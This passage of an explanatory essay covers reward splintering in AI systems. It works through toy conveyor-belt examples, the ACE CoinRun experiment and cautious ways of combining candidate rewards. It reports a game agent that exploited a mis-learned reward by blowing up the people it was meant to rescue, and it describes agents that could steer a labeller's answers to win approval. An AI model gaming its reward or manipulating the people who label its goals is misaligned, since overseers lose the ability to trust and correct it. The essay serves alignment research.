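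The weights matter just as much. If "count red" has probability $p$ and "count cubes" has probability $1 - p$, each red egg adds $1 - |2p - 1|$. Suppose the second reward counts palladium instead of cubes, and "contains palladium" is five units more complex than "is red" for this learner. The palladium reward then has 1/148 of the weight of "count red", and each red cube full of vanadium adds only 0.013. A factory that wants palladium would get almost no warning, because the complexity penalty has left the right reward with very little weight.

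### Rewards trained to disagree

Somebody has to supply the candidate rewards, which is easy with four features, but nobody can list every rule that would fit a set of photographs. Training the same learner several times may not produce different candidates either. On the conveyor belt, linear learners that start from zero all learn the same majority vote, so their predictions never differ, even on the objects they all get wrong.

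Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train models that fit the same labels but make different predictions on other inputs. *CoinRun* mentions two methods. Teney and colleagues train a collection of models with a penalty when their gradients point the same way, which pushes them to respond to different features. DivDis trains one model with several output heads that must all fit the labels. It penalises the mutual information between the heads' predictions on extra, unlabelled data, which is how much one prediction reveals about another.

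On the conveyor belt, the mutual information between two heads depends on which unlabelled objects the learner gets. If they are ordinary rubes and bleggs in equal numbers, a colour head and a shape head always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for two colour heads. If all sixteen kinds of object are equally common, the colour and shape heads have zero mutual information, so the penalty favours them over two colour heads. But colour then also has zero mutual information with some strange rules that fit every label. One such rule classifies an object as a rube when an odd number of its colour, shape and texture are typical of rubes, which works because a rube has three such features and a blegg has none. Two heads also fail to flag some unfamiliar objects. A colour head and a shape head agree on six of the fourteen kinds missing from training, such as a furred glowing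 red cube. With one head for each of the four features, all fourteen kinds cause a disagreement (own calculation).

The best-known test of this idea in reinforcement learning uses the platform game in which agents learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. Varying the coin's position in training reduces the problem, as Langosco and colleagues found, but that needs training levels with a reward for the coin in its new places. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong and four co-authors instead gave the agent new levels and no further rewards. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), works in four steps:

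1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and records which situations earned a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps of each.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old ones and produces two candidate rewards. One corresponds to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
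4. The agent either maximises the average of the two (the "prudent" version) or shows a person one high-scoring image for each and asks which is right. It then practises in the new levels for 100,000 time steps, scoring itself by the chosen reward.

The researchers tested their agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| baseline that only moves and jumps right | 55.50% | – |
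| ordinary training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| prudent ACE, no answer from a person | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one answer from a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The agents' behaviour also suggests that ACE found the right goal. In one level, the ordinary agent leaves the coin behind and jumps against the right-hand wall forever, while the ACE agent turns back for the coin. In another, the coin lies just in front of some monsters. The ordinary agent stays away from them and gets stuck, but the ACE agent goes straight to the coin.

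It is hard to know how far to trust this result. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds the two rewards. The ACE agent also had 100,000 steps of practice in the new levels, and the paper doesn't report how an ordinary agent does with the same practice, though that is very little compared with the 200 million steps of the original training. Even with the right reward selected, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. The prudent version also faced a fairly easy conflict, because an agent can often reach both the wall and the coin in a single level, whereas the machine with three batches can't have both ten red eggs and ten blue cubes.

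One reader of the coin results argued that an AI good enough at science to be dangerous would notice, unprompted, that two goals fit its past rewards, give them similar odds and look for an experiment to tell them apart, such as asking a person. This may well be true of a system that treats its goal as an open question. But an agent that has already learned running right as its goal has no reason to investigate, however good it is at designing experiments. Armstrong similarly distinguishes an AI that knows which course people would consider best from one that follows that course.

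### A changed world and a changed model

A commenter on Armstrong's early work on model splintering questioned what the learner should watch for. The commenter argued that Armstrong had too closely linked leaving the training distribution, which happens to a learner, with refining a model, which the learner does itself. In the commenter's example, a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs learns to go by colour and later receives pictures of white cats and black dogs. Its features and probabilities are the same as before, so it hasn't refined its model, yet it now gets the animals wrong.

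Armstrong asked in reply why the difference mattered, since a remedy for one case might work for the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. Designers can guard against a changed world by controlling what the system encounters or having it check for unfamiliar inputs. To guard against a changed model, they can build safeguards into the learning system that make dangerous kinds of splintering less likely. Both agreed that the options are much the same once the problem has started. The commenter included switching the system off among them, while Armstrong was more interested in what an agent could do for itself while still running.

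In the conveyor belt example, a red egg causes trouble even though the learner's four inputs stay the same, and a new metal detector causes trouble even though the objects look the same as before. The splintering measure works in both cases because it needs only a set of candidate rewards and a set of possible actions. The remedies differ, though. Keeping eggs off the belt until somebody has labelled a red one would prevent the first problem but not the second.

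The commenter also proposed preventing reward splintering by defining the reward only in terms of raw sensor readings and motor commands, and keeping those definitions fixed whatever else the system learns. A reward based on the camera's colour reading would not change when a metal detector was added. But it would be useless to a factory that wants palladium, and a machine could earn it by using red paint.

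### Choosing what to ask

Armstrong advises the agent to ask for the labels that best distinguish between high-weight rewards that are hard to maximise together. The choice of object makes a big difference. As an example, a colour-only labeller judges one extra object for the equal-weight learner described earlier (own calculation).

| Extra object, labelled "rube" | Weights afterwards (colour, shape, texture, luminance) | Sixteen kinds, judged by colour |
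|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 8 right, 6 ties, 2 wrong |
| smooth dark red egg | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3 | 12 right, 4 wrong |
| furred glowing red egg | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 16 right |

The smooth dark egg shows only that shape doesn't matter, so the learner still divides the weight among the other three features. The furred glowing egg shares only its colour with a rube, so when the labeller calls it a rube, the learner has to put all the weight on colour.

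The furred glowing egg was a lucky choice, however, since the learner didn't know that the labeller went by colour. If the answer had been "blegg", three features would still have been in play. A learner that considers all four features equally likely, and assumes the labeller uses just one of them, can do better by choosing objects that split the possibilities in half:

| Object shown | If the rule is colour | If shape | If texture | If luminance |
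|---|---|---|---|---|
| smooth glowing red egg | rube | blegg | rube | blegg |
| furred glowing red cube | rube | rube | blegg | blegg |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers, so two questions always identify the rule. Testing one feature at a time takes one to three questions, or 2.25 on average. If the learner already gives colour more than a 40% chance of being the rule, starting with the furred glowing red egg takes fewer questions on average (own calculation).

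More questions of this kind make the learner surer of the labelling rule, which may not be the reward it should learn. Suppose the learner has a metal detector and is choosing between "count red" and "count palladium". The two disagree about a red cube full of vanadium, so the learner asks about one. The labeller can't see inside and says "rube", so the learner rejects "count palladium", even though that is what the factory wants. The learner had even odds of being right before it asked, and the answer has made it confident in the wrong reward. It should report the detector's reading along with the question, unless it also knows what the labeller believes about red objects.

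### Acting without an answer

When nobody is available to answer, or the agent has to act at once, it can look for a plan that is acceptable under every candidate reward. In the example with three batches, maximising the worse of the two rewards selects the red cubes, which score 6 under both. Maximising the equal mixture of the two rewards also selects the red cubes, which score 6 against 5 for the next-best batch.

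The two approaches differ if the machine can make only 4 red cubes. The mixture then scores the red cubes at 4 and either of the other batches at 5, so an agent that maximises it gambles on eggs or blue cubes. Maximising the worst case still selects the red cubes, as long as the machine can't combine part of one batch with part of another (own calculation, like the others in this part). Armstrong suggests that the agent start out over-cautious and learn a better-fitting form of caution as it finds out more about people's preferences. His example of a cautious start is a smooth minimum, which stays close to the worst reward but takes some account of the others.

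Inverse reward design, an earlier method that Armstrong compares with his own, also relies on the worst case. It treats the reward that a designer wrote for the training environment as evidence about the true reward. The agent maximises the minimum of all the rewards that could have led to the same signals in training. Armstrong's proposal differs mainly in emphasis, since he thinks of a known reward whose features have become uncertain. He also ties caution to splintering, so an agent acts normally while its candidate rewards agree and becomes more careful as they diverge.

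A comment under *Reward Splintering for AI Design* describes a simpler form of caution, which gives bad aspects more weight than good ones. Suppose something matches a desirable feature by 84% and an undesirable one by 52%. With equal weights the total is 84 − 52 = 32, but if bad aspects count double, it is 84 − 104 = −20 and the agent leaves the thing alone. Any factor above about 1.6 makes the total negative.

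All these rules depend on the units of the rewards, much as the majority vote depended on the strength of the shape sensor. If "count cubes" gives 3 points per cube, ten blue cubes score 15 under the equal mixture and six red cubes score 12, so the agent makes blue cubes. The worst-case rule has the same problem. Suppose the machine can also make a mixed batch of 8 red eggs and 3 blue cubes. With 1 point per cube, the lower of the batch's two scores is 3 and the agent prefers the red cubes, but with 3 points per cube, the lower score is 8 and the agent prefers the mixed batch.

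Dividing each reward by its highest achievable score removes this effect, but adding or subtracting a constant can still change what the agent does. If we subtract 20 from the "count cubes" reward, it ranks the batches as before but is now always the lower of the two rewards, so an agent that maximises the worst case will maximise cubes. A better rule is to minimise the largest regret under any of the rewards, where regret is how far a batch falls short of the best possible score. Six red cubes fall 4 short under each reward, and ten red eggs fall 10 short under one of them. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change these shortfalls.

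Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study a further difficulty, which is that reward functions learned from two different sources can conflict. The standard way to combine evidence is to multiply the likelihoods, but this can go badly wrong if one source doesn't work the way the learner assumes. For example, the labels might support colour with 99% confidence and texture with 1%, while a worker's demonstrations support shape with 99% confidence and texture with 1%. Multiplying eliminates colour and shape and leaves texture as a certainty, although each source gave it only 1%. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the learner should instead fall back on a broader range of rewards. Here that would mean keeping both colour and shape, and a cautious agent would then make red cubes.

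Choosing cautiously between candidate rewards doesn't help if all of them are wrong. Suppose the factory wants palladium, the six red cubes contain vanadium and the ten blue cubes contain palladium. An agent that knows only "count red" and "count cubes" will choose red cubes as the safe compromise and produce no palladium, whereas gambling on "count cubes" might have produced some. If the agent can make only red cubes, its splintering measure is also zero.

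Armstrong has a partial answer for features that never varied in training. An AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones might replace all the people with humanoid robots, because its training data contained only humans and no labels for robots. He suggests adding a term such as $\alpha \log Q(e)$ to the reward, where $Q(e)$ is how probable situation $e$ was in training, so that the agent loses reward by moving towards unfamiliar situations. He admits that the term is probably too restrictive as it stands. Any date after training would count as unfamiliar, so designers would have to list the features that may change freely.

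### A game in which the score bar stood in for the rescues

Armstrong's *Value generalisation value correction* (2026) combines detection, correction and caution in one small experiment. In a game called "Humans", people fleeing danger enter from the left of the screen, and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the right-hand side before they expire. Pressing "d" makes the person furthest to the right drill through the obstacle in front. Pressing "e" makes that person explode, which clears some blocks but kills them and anyone nearby. A large frowning face then appears to mark this as a mistake. A yellow bar at the top of the screen grows with each rescue.

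A person played several games well and labelled each rescue as an increase in reward. A reward model learned to recognise these moments from the ten frames before and the ten frames after. It was almost perfect on new examples. But when Armstrong edited the images to separate the rescue from the growing bar, the bar growing alone triggered the reward much more readily than a rescue alone. The model had mostly learned to detect the growing bar, which is much easier to detect than a person walking off the screen.

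In normal play, this made no difference, because each rescue made the bar grow. But the frowning face, which the designer had added as a safety measure, was also yellow and covered the bar. It triggered the learned reward more strongly than any rescue did, and for longer. An agent trained on that reward pressed "e" repeatedly and blew everybody up.

Armstrong then wanted the agent to detect the error without being told which features mattered. The agent collected the highest-scoring moments from the person's games and from its own, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Any two sets of images differ somehow, so Armstrong compared this difference with the difference between levels 0–9 and levels 10–19, using about 400 images in each of four groups. The classifier separated the person's high-scoring moments from the agent's in its first pass through the data, but took longer to separate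 the two sets of levels. The high-scoring moments therefore differed more between the person's games and the agent's than between the two sets of levels.

The agent could stop there and ask a person whether both kinds of moment deserve a high reward. Armstrong tried to have the agent correct the reward without asking. The agent trained a second reward model on the original examples, with its own suspicious moments added as examples of low reward. This second model represents what the reward would be if the first model were wrong. An agent that maximised the corrected reward pressed "d" constantly, which is close to the best strategy. The classifier couldn't easily tell this agent's high-scoring moments from the person's.

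The agent now had two candidate rewards and some evidence in favour of the second. Armstrong tested five cautious ways to combine them. For the methods that mixed the rewards, he normalised each reward by what an agent could achieve by maximising it alone.

| Combined reward | Result |
|---|---|
| worse of the two at each moment | near-optimal, almost everyone saved |
| worse of the two over a whole game | near-optimal, almost everyone saved |
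| mixture, corrected reward counts double | almost as good |
| mixture, equal weights | in between, and unstable in training |
| mixture, original reward counts double | disastrous |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that blowing people up achieves 100% of what is possible under the original reward and nothing under the corrected one, while saving them achieves a third of what is possible under the original and 100% under the corrected one. An equal mixture of the two rewards then gives explosions 0.50 and rescues 0.67. If the original reward counts double, explosions lead by 0.67 to 0.56. The order changes when the original reward has 60% of the weight, so a small shift from an equal mixture can reverse it. Using the worst case, which is the lower of each option's two scores, gives explosions 0 and rescues a third without requiring a choice of weight (own calculation).

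The correction step relies on the assumption that high-scoring moments unlike those in training are bad. That suited this game, but Armstrong points out that such moments could also be a better way of getting what the person wants. In the conveyor belt example, a shop that wants red objects would be delighted with a machine that discovers how to make red eggs cheaply. If the equal-weight learner adds one smooth dark red egg to its training data as a blegg, all the weight moves to shape (own calculation), and the learner then rejects the eggs the shop would have bought.

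Another doubt comes from a reader who reran the published code and reported the results in an unreviewed comment. In the rerun, the extra negative examples changed how the agent behaved but hardly changed the concept the reward model had learned. A growing bar with no rescue scored 0.578 before the correction and 0.597 after it, while a rescue with a frozen bar scored close to zero both times. The results were similar with any number of negative examples up to the 720 used in the original experiment.

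The reader's explanation is that the negative examples came from actual play, in which a rescue never happens without the bar growing. Such examples can remove a particular exploit, but they can't teach the model what a rescue is. The algebra used for the conveyor belt gives the same result. If the model has one feature each for the rescue, the bar and the frowning face, labelling explosions as worthless brings the face's weight to zero, but the other two weights can still be any pair that sums to 1. Adding a single rescue with a frozen bar, labelled 1, puts all of that weight on the rescue (own calculation).

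The reader tried this as well, by redrawing frames so that a rescue took place while the bar stood still, and labelling them as positive. As few as 40 of these frames raised the score for a rescue with a frozen bar above zero. The score for a growing bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191, even though no such example was labelled negative. These results came from levels that the model hadn't trained on. They support using counterfactual examples, but the method loses part of what Armstrong wanted, because somebody had to know that the bar was the problem before redrawing it. The negative examples didn't require knowing this and were enough to stop the explosions, but they would presumably fail again if anything else in the game made the bar grow.

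### False alarms and steered answers

A classifier that compares old and new situations detects any difference, whether or not it matters to the reward. A new batch of slightly darker red dye would trigger it. Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if real conflicts are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 objects are red eggs or blue cubes, and that a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of ordinary objects. It will raise about 110 alarms, only 10 of them real (own calculation). A labeller who has answered a hundred pointless questions may stop looking carefully. The splintering measure, by contrast, ignores differences that don't affect what the agent should do, but it can't react to a reward that isn't among the candidates.

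The commenter who distinguished changed worlds from changed models also warned against expecting a detector to catch every bad situation in advance. Armstrong replied that he sees detection as a matter of degree and one part of a longer process, in which the agent also works out what to do next.

That process fails if the agent can influence the answers. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while maximising it, instead of finishing the learning first. Such an agent may have an incentive to influence what it learns. Suppose a machine is meant to make rubes, and can make either 12 red eggs or 10 blue cubes. The labeller has never thought about red eggs, and will say "rube" if asked whether a red object is a rube, but "blegg" if asked whether an egg is a rube. If the machine can predict both answers, and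 training has taught it to get the highest final score, it will ask about the red object and then make the 12 red eggs with the labeller's approval.

Probability theory offers a check on this. If a learner gives colour a 50% chance, the average probability it expects to hold after an honest question must also be 50%, because otherwise it should have changed its estimate already. A learner that is at 50% now and expects to be at 100% after asking isn't gathering evidence (own reasoning). The check requires access to the learner's probabilities, which must reflect what it actually believes.

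In *Reward Splintering for AI Design*, Armstrong suggests training the agent on examples of questions that people have marked as manipulative or not, so that it prefers questions like the honest ones. The agent can also ask people to judge new examples, but a sufficiently capable agent could learn to steer those answers too. At that point, he writes, people have nothing left to teach it, because it could just as easily have got them to teach it the opposite. It would have to extend its reward by its own judgement, and he would add a further layer of caution at the end. A comment under the same post proposes a safeguard at an earlier stage, where the part of the system that decides when and what to ask doesn't share the goals of the part that acts. In the conveyor belt example, the part choosing the questions would then gain nothing from the two extra eggs.
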